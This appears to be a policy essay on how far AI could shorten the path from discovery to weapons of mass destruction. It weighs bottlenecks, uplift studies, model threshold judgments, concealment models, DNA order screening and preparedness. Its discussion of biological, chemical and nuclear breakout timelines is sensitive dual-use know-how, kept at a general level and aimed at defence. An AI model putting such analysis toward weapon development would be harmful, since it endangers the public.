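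The 1946 plan fits the design rule best on paper. It would have cut the time needed for detection and confirmation to almost nothing and still left a year of warning, but it required each side to give up the weapon it wanted most. The bans on plutonium separation and chemical weapons got further, partly because states gave up less by accepting them. Recycling plutonium saved little money, and gas had limited military value against well-protected troops.

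However, states may violate a ban even when it appears to require them to give up little. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, when his advisers saw little military use for them. Soviet leaders, who valued the weapons far more, signed the ban and expanded their programme. The convention provided no inspections that might have revealed this to the United States.

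## How much of the time from discovery to weapon can AI remove?

The regimes described so far dealt with weapons that already existed. Inventors of a new weapon must first turn a scientific discovery into something that works, and AI might shorten the time that takes. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb six years and seven months later, in July 1945. A German chemist looking for insecticides discovered the nerve agent tabun in December 1936, and a German factory began producing it more than five years later, in 1942.

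Scientific thinking took up only part of either interval. President Roosevelt did not approve full-scale plants for making bomb material until the end of December 1942, four years after the discovery of fission. Physics took some of those four years, and convincing officials that a bomb was worth the money took much of the rest. Building the plants, producing the material and finishing the design took another two and a half years. Even if AI had done all the early physics in a week and Roosevelt had approved the plants the next day, the first bomb would probably not have come until 1941. The tabun factory also took more than two years to build.

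### From an idea to a usable weapon

The path has roughly six stages, and AI can help with all of them, but not equally.

| Stage | What AI could speed up | What still takes physical time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Searching the literature, proposing and ranking ideas | Experiments to confirm that an effect is real |
| Design | Calculation and simulation | Prototypes |
| Materials | Planning and purchasing | Mining, processing and shipping |
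| Production | Planning a plant and diagnosing its faults | Building and running it |
| Testing | Predicting results, so that fewer tests are necessary | The tests themselves |
| Delivery | Guidance software | Building vehicles and training people to use them |

Most of the effort to build the first atomic bombs went into producing the nuclear material. The plants that made the uranium and plutonium took more than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money, while Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took about 4 percent.

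### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a weapon takes five years, of which two are thinking and three are physical work, and AI makes the thinking ten times faster.

time remaining = physical time + thinking time ÷ speed-up

That gives 3 + 2 ÷ 10, or 3.2 years. Making the thinking ten times faster makes the whole project only about 1.6 times faster, and infinitely fast thinking would still leave three years. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument about computers in 1967.

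The table keeps the two years of thinking and changes the amount of physical work.

| Physical work | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.2 years | 3.02 years |
| 6 months | 8.4 months | 6.2 months |
| 2 weeks | 12 weeks | 3 weeks |

Only the last path shrinks to weeks, and even then a tenfold speed-up isn't enough.

The formula assumes that thinking and physical work happen one after the other. If two years of design work happen alongside three years of plant construction, the project takes three years, and faster design saves no time.

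But better thinking can also reduce the physical work. Suppose the three years consist of 18 months of construction and six three-month rounds of testing. If AI predicts results well enough that two rounds are sufficient, the physical work falls to two years and the total to 2.2 years. Automation might also shorten each round, so evidence on laboratories matters as much as evidence on how capable the models are.

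### Laboratories that run themselves

In November 2026 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described AutoDNA, a laboratory designed around AI, in *Nature*. The Chinese news outlet 网易科技 reported in *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) that the laboratory coordinated more than 20 kinds of instrument and carried out over 11,000 steps of biological experiments.

In October, Google described a smaller system in which an AI agent designs molecules, has a robot test them, and uses the results to change its next designs (张, 2026, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*). The software keeps an updated model of the workbench, including the position of the robot arm and the amount of liquid in each container, and checks for likely accidents before the robot moves. In one search, a molecule looked better than earlier ones, but a control experiment showed that it did not really recognise its target. The agent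 changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google calls the system a research prototype, and its scientists still review the designs and supervise the robot.

A laboratory that runs around the clock works 168 hours a week, compared with perhaps 40 for a person. That could cut the time for work limited by labour by about three-quarters, but it doesn't make cells grow faster. Breakdowns also reduce the gain, and people still have to fix the robots, as the title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) suggests.

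These laboratories mostly shorten the time between designing something and finding out whether it works, and they help much less when a project is waiting on a factory.

### A working design and a list of candidates

In August 2026 *Science* published the first complete virus genomes designed by AI. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and are harmless to people, and doctors might one day use them against antibiotic-resistant infections. Researchers led by Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models that learn from genetic sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. The models generated thousands of candidates. The team built 285 of them and 16 worked, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). Some of the 16 killed bacteria better than the natural virus they resembled.

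About 1 design in 18 worked, so the researchers still needed a laboratory to find out which ones. But they could build and test the designs in batches, so the 269 failures took much less time than they would have one by one.

The blog post *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) objects that the designs relied heavily on a known virus. It compares the system to a language model that has seen a famous poem many times and produces a slightly altered version. This is a good objection to calling the viruses new, but it is less reassuring about speed, because variations on a known virus can also be useful, for medicine or for harm.

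The stronger reason for caution is that a bacteriophage is unusually easy to test. Researchers can add it to bacteria in a dish and see whether the bacteria die, but they can't use a dish to find out how a new disease would behave in people.

In 2022, researchers reversed a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and it generated 40,000 candidates in under six hours, as MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) recalls. The result showed how little effort the discovery stage might need. But any of the candidates might be less toxic than predicted, impossible to make, or too unstable to store. If one chemist needed a week to make and test each one, the full list would take almost 770 years. A weapon would also require ingredients and a means of delivery, which the list does not include.

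A better model could choose the ten most promising, which would take ten weeks. That would help a weapons programme far more than a longer list would, but the programme would still have to make enough of the substance to use.

### Does AI make up for inexperience?

Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to write down, such as steady hands, a sense of when something looks wrong, and the habits of a particular laboratory. According to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), the difficulty of acquiring it outside professional laboratories has historically been one of the main safeguards against the misuse of science.

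*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of that safeguard. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks modelled on making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the best AI models of the time with some safety filters switched off. The others could use the internet but not AI. Both groups were told the goals and given safety training, but received no other instruction.

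Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily explain. When the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or even made success less likely. People with AI generally got further through the procedures, and they finished one basic task about six days sooner.

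Six days out of eight weeks is a modest gain. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial provides little evidence about how AI affects the time needed to complete them.

AI helps far more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology questions and exercises. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and sometimes did better than experts. The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That would fit the bottleneck in the formula, with a large gain in thinking and a small one in physical work.

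*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reanalysed the study using participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. It found that the models had often given wrong advice at a planning stage that required no manual skill. Of the 77 people with AI, only 29 reached the bench with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having got through the planning stage, which made bench work look like the main obstacle.

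The success rate at the bench was therefore about 41 percent rather than 21 percent. The 29 may have been the most capable participants, so the others might have done worse even with a correct plan. But 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and another trial might well find a larger effect.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people treat very different skills as a single barrier. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They think the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills.

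That seems right about basic skills, but the trial is a reason not to take it too far. About 94 percent of the participants failed, even with a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks to practise. The hardest skill on the list matters most for a new weapon, because nobody has documented how a new procedure fails.

### What developers think their models can do

Before releasing a model, AI companies test whether it could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic uses two thresholds, one for known chemical and biological weapons and one for new ones. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts who are the limiting factor in developing new ones.

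Anthropic reached the same verdict on its next model, Mythos 5.2, in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which participants, some of them working on bacteriophages, used the model for 16 hours. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it. If 16 hours is two working days, the model made the work about 7.5 times faster, not far from the tenfold speed-up assumed above. With 7.5 in place of ten, the five-year project would take just under 3.3 years.

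The quality of the work was less impressive, with no report scoring above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Producing unworkable plans 7.5 times faster may only use up more laboratory time.

In August, Anthropic had also changed its threshold for new weapons, in its *Risk Report* (2026), from AI that could "significantly help" people trying to develop them to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The company says its models may already provide significant help, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A model can therefore now be below the threshold while providing help that could have put it over a year ago. The new wording may be justified, since help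 and replacement are different dangers, but help is enough to shorten the time it takes to develop a weapon.

In an outside review, MCNAIR pointed out that the September verdict depended heavily on exercises with human participants. These exercises are slow to run, and Anthropic's next model followed about ten weeks later.

Evidence about other models is weaker but suggests the same conclusion. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found no material help for novices in a planning exercise, but the trial was too small to rule out an effect. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a laboratory design task from start to finish.

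### What the sceptics still have right

The sceptics' case has three parts: skilled hands, supplies and organisation. Automated laboratories weaken them to different degrees.

The argument that AI cannot replace skilled hands has weakened the most. In interviews for *Beyond the Desk* (2026), working scientists doubted that AI could match a person's feel for delicate samples. One said that AI could not plan a whole experiment because it could not connect the different stations in a laboratory. A few months later, AutoDNA connected more than 20 kinds of instrument, though in a laboratory designed for the purpose, which most are not. Someone also has to build or buy an automated laboratory, so this change helps a government or a large company sooner than it helps a lone amateur.

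A robot uses up the same materials as a person, so automating the work doesn't remove the need for supplies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some experts still regard equipment and regulated materials as significant obstacles for novices. AI can handle the purchasing, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) identifies the distinctive danger as a single automated system that combines knowledge, planning, procurement and physical work. Even that system would need suppliers willing to fill its orders.

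*Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2014 book by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, makes the best-known argument that poor organisation can hold back a weapons programme. She found that well-funded programmes failed because their scientists worked in isolation, their managers interfered and secrecy kept people from sharing what they knew. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks are not known to have hurt anyone.

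AI may help by allowing a smaller team, which would need less coordination and include fewer people who might talk. Montgomery, whom Allison and Herzog cite as a sceptic, expects states to struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they did in the past. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is already everywhere, so states will have people who know how to use it. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of military drone operations. The comparison works well for software and small machines but less well for an enrichment plant.

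Forecasters also seem to think that laboratory skill is only one of several barriers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

### A programme that is harder to find

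AI could reduce warning time without making a weapon any faster to build. If it helps a state hide its work, others will detect the work later, when the state has less left to do. Allison and Herzog modeled this contest between hiding and detection for nuclear weapons.

They give concealment a score of 20 at the start and detection a score of 50. Concealment then follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off. They put the ceiling at 120, on the grounds that materials and physics limit what even a superhuman designer could achieve:

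concealment after t years = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here g is the growth rate. Detection rises in steps, gaining 5 points in year 3 and 4 more in year 7.

In the model, states begin a secret attempt on average once every 20 years. The chance of catching an attempt depends on the gap between the two scores and never falls below 10 percent. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years. The last column shows that number with a crash effort to improve detectors, which adds 12 points in year 1 and 10 points in each of years 3 and 6, and makes detection more reliable whenever detection is ahead.

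| Case | Growth rate | Early doubling time | Concealment takes the lead | Undetected attempts | With better detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.23 | 36 months | Year 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 0.33 | 25 months | Year 4.4 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 1.19 | 7 months | Year 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

An expected 0.40 attempts means a 33 percent chance of at least one.

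Nearly everything else in the table depends on when concealment overtakes detection. As the lead changes, the share of attempts detected drops sharply, from about 98 percent when detection is 10 points ahead to about 12 percent when it is 10 points behind. Once concealment is ahead, undetected attempts accumulate at about 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045 a year. In the fastest case, this continues for 8.9 years, for a total of 0.40 undetected attempts.

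With better detectors, the crossover does not happen within the decade in the slow case. In the middle case, they delay it from year 4.4 to year 7.2. In the fastest case, they delay it by only about four months, and even installing all three upgrades in year 1 would delay it only until year 2.

These versions assume that states try equally often no matter how easy it is to hide. If easier hiding leads more states to try, the number of undetected attempts in the fastest case rises to 1.44, and better detectors reduce it to 0.90. The detectors prevent more attempts under this assumption, but there is still a 59 percent chance of at least one undetected attempt.

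Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast, and they chose most of its numbers by judgment. The attempt rate has some support, since they count four serious secret programmes uncovered since 1991, two of which began before then. The ceiling has much less support. Detectors fail in the fastest case because concealment can reach 120 while even the improved detectors reach only 82, and neither figure comes from measurement.

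The seven-month doubling time comes from trends in what AI models can do, and nobody has shown that the ability to hide an enrichment plant grows at the same rate. A model may write better cover stories every year, but the plant still needs a building, electricity and parts. If concealment improves continuously and detection improves only after crises, early upgrades to detection are worth much more than late ones. This is probably the most useful result, because it depends least on the exact scores.

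The model also treats each attempt as instantaneous, so it gives the probability that others miss a programme but not how much warning they would have if they noticed it halfway through.

### Which weapons could take weeks?

No one is known to have gone from a scientific discovery to a working weapon of mass destruction in weeks, with or without AI. A timeline of "weeks or less" is hypothetical, and its plausibility depends on the physical work required.

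| Weapon | What probably sets the pace | Could AI bring it down to weeks? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, starting without material | Building plants and enriching uranium | No |
| Nuclear, with highly enriched uranium in stock | Weaponisation | Only if most of the other work is already complete |
| Known chemical agent | Ingredients and plant | It can take weeks without AI |
| New chemical agent | Making, testing and scaling up | Unlikely |
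| Known biological agent | Skill and materials | Possibly, for an experienced team with a laboratory |
| New biological agent | Testing | Possible in principle, if its makers accept an untested weapon |
| Software | Finding flaws and testing attacks | Yes |

For nuclear weapons, enrichment remains the bottleneck, and advice from AI can't reduce the separative work needed to enrich a kilogram of uranium. AI could help a state design its centrifuges and plan its purchases, which might take months or even years off a programme like Iraq's. It could also speed up the calculations in weaponisation. Suppose weaponisation takes four months, which is within the American estimate for Iran in spring 2025. If half of that time were calculation and AI made that half ten times faster, weaponisation would still take a little over two months.

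A state with a chemical plant it can convert may already be only weeks from producing a known agent, so AI has little time to remove. AI could matter more by finding a new agent that existing controls don't cover, but much work can follow the discovery, as it did with the tabun factory.

Biological weapons are the most worrying of the three because they need the least material and can be made in a small laboratory instead of a factory. The remaining obstacles are skill, supplies and testing, and automated laboratories are getting better at skilled work and testing. Testing is the strongest reason to doubt that a new agent could be ready in weeks, since its makers could not be confident of its effect on people without trying it. A group willing to accept that uncertainty would save time, but its weapon might not work.

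Of all weapons, software comes closest to being made by thought alone. It needs no special materials, takes seconds to copy and can be delivered over the internet. Anthropic's September system card described Mythos 5.1 as the strongest model the company had released at cyber tasks, which include finding and exploiting software flaws. Preparing an attack on a well-defended target may still take weeks, but manufacturing doesn't impose a minimum time.

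Some wholly new weapons might share that property. If the invention is a better way to control drones that an army already owns, the physical work is finished before the discovery, and the new weapon could spread as a software update. A weapon that needs a new material or a new kind of plant will probably take years, as the bomb did. Inspectors could then look for a physical bottleneck, but only after someone had identified it. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report could name uranium as the material to watch in 1946 because years of work on the Manhattan Project had already shown that it was the bottleneck.

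## What can protect people if the weapon comes before the response?

Suppose AI helps someone build a weapon in three weeks, while others need one month to detect the work and two months to respond. With 30-day months, the design rule gives:

margin = 21 − 30 − 60 = −69 days

The builder would finish nine days before anyone noticed and 69 days before anyone could act effectively. Detecting the work on the first day would still leave governments 39 days late, and an instant response without earlier detection would leave them nine days late. Negotiators dealt with a similar shortfall in Iran by lengthening its path to a bomb, but a three-week path probably involves no centrifuge halls or uranium stocks to limit.

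### When thousands of people could try

More people can build a weapon that needs little equipment. If N actors are capable of it and each has a probability p of trying in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Yearly chance that each actor tries | 10 actors | 10,000 actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 63% |
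| 0.001% | 0.01% | 9.5% |

Ten thousand actors produce almost the same risk as the ten in the top row if each is a thousand times less likely to try. For comparison, Allison and Herzog assume one secret nuclear attempt every 20 years, which is about 0.5 percent a year for each of ten states.

The formula treats every decision as independent, although one well-publicised attack might inspire others. It also counts attempts, many of which would fail. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the chance of a successful attack is the figure in the next row down.

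Now suppose that in a given year ten states each have a 1 percent chance of trying and 10,000 other actors each have a 0.001 percent chance. The chance of at least one attempt that year is 18 percent. Diplomacy that persuaded all ten states never to try would reduce it only to 9.5 percent. Sanctions and threats work on governments because governments have trade, territory and power to lose, but nobody can threaten people they haven't identified. Diplomats would still need governments, mostly to police their own territory, but some governments would be willing and unable to do so.

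### Moving the alarm earlier

Warning can come before the dangerous work begins if the work depends on something people have to buy. For biological weapons, the best candidate is synthetic DNA, which companies make to order from a digital sequence. Researchers use it for vaccines, gene therapy and much else. A supplier can screen an order by comparing the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins and checking who the customer is.

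Screening orders can work even when diplomacy is too slow, because the supplier that receives the warning can also act on it. If an order arrives on the first day of a three-week project, governments that need two months to respond will be too late, but the supplier can refuse to ship without waiting for a government to confirm the warning or for allies to agree.

Until recently, American screening of synthetic DNA orders was voluntary or relied on suppliers' own assurances. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software verified by the National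 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the lab, must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

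The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) say that the policy also leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and that NIST may not get enough money to carry out its part. One of them, Kevin Esvelt of MIT, still expects the policy to make misuse harder.

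The software itself does well in tests. NIST tested six screening tools on 999 short sequences, half of them from dangerous organisms, without revealing which were which. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports that every tool caught at least 95 percent of the dangerous sequences and classified at least 97 percent of the whole set correctly. The paper's counts imply that the average tool missed about 1.5 percent of the dangerous sequences and wrongly flagged about 1.1 percent of the harmless ones.

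Even a false alarm rate that low creates a lot of work, because someone has to look into each alarm. If one order in 100,000 were malicious, the average tool would raise about 1,100 false alarms for each real one. Laird and colleagues warn that tired screeners may miss a malicious order. The NIST test used clear-cut cases and a different mix of harmless DNA from what customers normally order, so error rates in practice may be higher or lower.

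Companies have done much worse than the software. A 2024 study found that 36 of 38 suppliers were willing to fill orders designed to test their screening, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. An industry consortium called the study misleading and said its members had screened the orders correctly. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from an American think tank, cites unpublished tests that also found screening across the industry inadequate. Its authors work for Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, so they have an interest in the subject, but they also had access to evidence most outsiders haven't seen.

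How much screening helps depends heavily on how many suppliers do it. In IFP's model, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, and the benefit grows quickly once more than 50 to 60 percent of suppliers take part. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a buyer picks suppliers at random, screening stops 90 percent of bad orders wherever suppliers use it, and police catch half of the buyers whose orders it stops. The rest try again. If b is the share of suppliers that screen multiplied by 0.9, then:

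chance that the buyer eventually succeeds = (1 − b) ÷ (1 − b ÷ 2)

| Suppliers that screen | Chance that the buyer eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

Raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent lowers a buyer's chance of success by only five points, while raising it from 80 to 100 percent lowers it by 26. Reporting also matters, because if police never caught anyone, a persistent buyer would eventually succeed at any level of coverage below 100 percent.

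IFP's target is 80 percent, partly because it expects screening to discourage people from ordering. It cites LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2 percent of cars had the tracker, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had it. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a disease can't be recovered like a stolen car.

About 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA. A quarter are in the United States, a third in China and 11 percent in the EU, so mandates in all three would cover only 69 percent. Britain has made mandatory screening a priority, New Zealand has introduced a bill, and the EU's proposed Biotech Act includes a screening requirement. Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) reported that ministers were still arguing over other parts of the act in June. Hopkins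 (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American purchasing rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep access to the American market. IFP found a German company that had already upgraded its screening for that reason.

Screening synthetic DNA orders costs relatively little. By one estimate that IFP cites, each pound spent on mandatory screening in Britain would bring £3.50 in benefits, for a net gain of £150 million a year, which implies a cost of about £60 million a year. The benefits are speculative, because nobody is known to have made a biological weapon from synthetic DNA. Checking a customer costs about $14 by hand and a little over $1 with AI, while a typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210.

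Other safeguards could give warning at about the same stage or earlier. IFP wants controls at cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, and a shared credential that researchers could show to both DNA suppliers and AI platforms. An AI company might notice a dangerous project while its user is still planning it, which could add weeks of warning. But the evidence would be weaker, because students and vaccine researchers ask similar questions, and no company supervises a model that people run on their own computers. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* reports that Google DeepMind has shown it can watermark AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A watermark would help a screener trace a design to a cooperating tool, but its absence would prove little.

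### Agreeing on the response in advance

In most of the cases described earlier, governments spent far longer confirming, agreeing and deciding than acting. If they settled these matters beforehand, a two-month response might take three days. That wouldn't be enough in the three-week example, because detection alone takes a month. With an alarm on the first day as well, it would leave a margin of about 17 days.

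The danger is acting on a false alarm. Suppose a monitoring system looks for an attack every week and a real one is under way in one week out of 1,000. The system catches 99 percent of real attacks, but it also goes off in 1 percent of quiet weeks. When it goes off, the chance that the attack is real is:

0.99 × 0.001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) = 9 percent

About ten out of eleven automatic responses would therefore be mistakes. If a response also required an alarm from a second, equally accurate system, the chance that the attack was real would rise to 91 percent. This works only if the two systems' errors are independent, which they won't be if both rely on the same data.

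Nuclear planners have argued about this trade-off for decades. Under launch on warning, a country fires its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before the incoming warheads land. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time*, describes one side as mainly worried about accidents and errors, and the other as mainly worried that slower forces would deter less and create a race to rearm in a crisis. He mentions the Russian scare over a Norwegian research rocket as the kind of false alarm a system has to withstand. He proposes making waiting safer, with missile defences and command systems that could survive an attack, so that leaders have less reason to act on a warning alone.

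The same reasoning applies to faster weapons in general. A country whose people have some protection can more safely spend a few extra days checking an alarm.

Automatic responses make most sense where a mistake is easy to undo. A supplier can hold an order for two days and then apologise, and a health agency can hand out masks that turn out to be unnecessary, but nobody can take back an air strike. Governments are also reluctant to give up the decision to respond. They kept the decision to trigger snapback, and the Europeans took more than six years to use it.

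### Denying the inputs

Controlling a scarce input reduces the number of people who can try to build a weapon. If each has a 0.01 percent chance of trying in a year, cutting their number from 10,000 to 100 cuts the chance of at least one attempt that year from 63 percent to 1 percent. The 1946 plan for international ownership and the later restrictions on separated plutonium relied on the same principle, though there were already few actors then.

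A biological equivalent would be to let only a few licensed centres hold or make the most dangerous material. This would slow vaccine researchers, who need the same material, and give whoever ran the centres power over everyone else's work. A leak or theft at one of these centres might also be more serious.

Most laboratory supplies are poor candidates for control because they have too many innocent users and too many substitutes. Sentinel Bio and its research partners compared more than 200 possible points of intervention and found none as promising as synthetic DNA, though they thought collections of live pathogens were comparably important.

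A control can also fail because the dangerous ingredient is widely available. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery. No government could have kept those materials from its citizens, and software poses the same problem today.

### Shortening the defender's clock

If nobody can stop the weapon, the finish line that matters is the harm it does. For a contagious disease, the rule becomes:

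time from release to mass harm > time to notice the outbreak + time to protect people

The best-known attempt to shorten response time is the 100 Days Mission, which the G7 took up in 2021. It aims to have safe, effective and affordable tests, treatments and vaccines within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The first widely tested COVID-19 vaccine was authorised 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome, and IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage.

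The world isn't ready to meet the 100-day goal. In January, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks the mission, warned in *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) that preparedness was becoming "increasingly fragile". It said outbreaks in 2025, including mpox, Ebola and measles, had exposed persistent weaknesses in early detection, coordination and access. Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness* reports the secretariat's view that the goal can't be met in many regions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the US system "structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats".

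A hundred days is also a long time in a fast outbreak. Suppose health authorities identify an outbreak at 100 cases and the number doubles every week.

| Situation | Cases when the vaccine is ready |
|---|---|
| Vaccine after 100 days | 2 million |
| The same, with the outbreak identified two weeks earlier | 500,000 |
| Vaccine after 50 days | 14,000 |
| Vaccine after 100 days, with cases doubling every two weeks | 14,000 |
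| Vaccine after 50 days, with cases doubling every two weeks | 1,200 |

This calculation assumes simple exponential growth, which ignores immunity and the precautions people take when they are frightened. It also ends when the vaccine is ready, although vaccinating people takes much longer. Still, halving the growth rate does as much good as developing the vaccine twice as fast, and in some ways it is easier, because masks and clean air don't have to match a particular virus.

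Enough protection can stop an outbreak altogether. If each infected person infects R others on average, cases start to fall once precautions prevent more than this share of infections:

1 − 1 ÷ R

For R = 1.5 the share is one-third, and for R = 3 it is two-thirds. Stockpiled masks can help if people have them nearby and wear them properly. Ventilation and filters work even before anyone notices the outbreak. In a well-mixed room, raising the clean air supply from one air change an hour to five cuts the concentration of airborne particles by about 80 percent. In 2023 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended aiming for at least five. Infections would fall by less, because people also catch diseases at close range and in places nobody has upgraded.

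Governments and building owners have to pay for all this before they know whether an attack will come. But cleaner air also reduces ordinary respiratory illness, so the money isn't wasted even if no attack comes. Similarly, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who commented on the new American screening policy, wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness because they help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

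Protection may also discourage an attack, because an attacker who expects the target to recover quickly has less to gain. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biosecurity (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), is organised around this idea. But the prospect of a quick recovery won't discourage someone who would be satisfied with a few deaths.

### Threatening retaliation

Deterrence by retaliation doesn't need warning time. The threat of a response can give a potential attacker a reason not to start, even if the response would come months after the attack. The threat lowers p but doesn't change breakout time or warning time.

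Deterrence by threat of retaliation depends on identifying the attacker, which is why Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat better attribution as part of deterrence. A missile's path shows where it came from, but a disease may spread for weeks before anyone suspects an attack, and investigators may then struggle to tell a deliberate release from an accident or a natural outbreak. An attacker who thinks investigators have only a 20 percent chance of identifying the culprit will discount even a severe threat by four-fifths. A government under pressure to retaliate quickly might also punish the wrong country.

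The threat of retaliation works best against states. If it halved the chance of an attempt by each of the ten states in the mixed example above, the total yearly chance would fall from 18 to 14 percent. The threat of prison or death may deter some members of a small group, but not those who expect to die or believe that nobody will find them.

### Striking or policing first

An air strike can stop a weapon only if the attacker knows where the weapon is. Even the Syrian reactor went unnoticed for about six years. To stop a three-week project, an attacker would usually have to strike on suspicion, and if a small group were running the project, the target might be a rented room in a friendly country.

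The alternative is to watch everyone, a possibility Bostrom explores in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one may be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states have a limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has a limited ability to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes his definition of devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

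The Next Web (2019) lists Bostrom's four possible solutions: restrict technological development, change the range of human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. Bostrom thinks the first two have limited promise as general solutions. For the third, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that software monitors continuously. He concludes that there is a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance and policing, meaning a reason that other considerations may outweigh. He argues that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that his vulnerable world hypothesis is false, but he doesn't assert that it is true.

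The many-actors formula shows why he says "extremely effective". If 10,000 actors each have a 0.01 percent chance of trying in a given year, there is on average one attempt a year. If police stop 90 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds within ten years is still 63 percent. If they stop 99 percent, it is 9.5 percent. Police would need that success rate in every country, including those that refused to take part.

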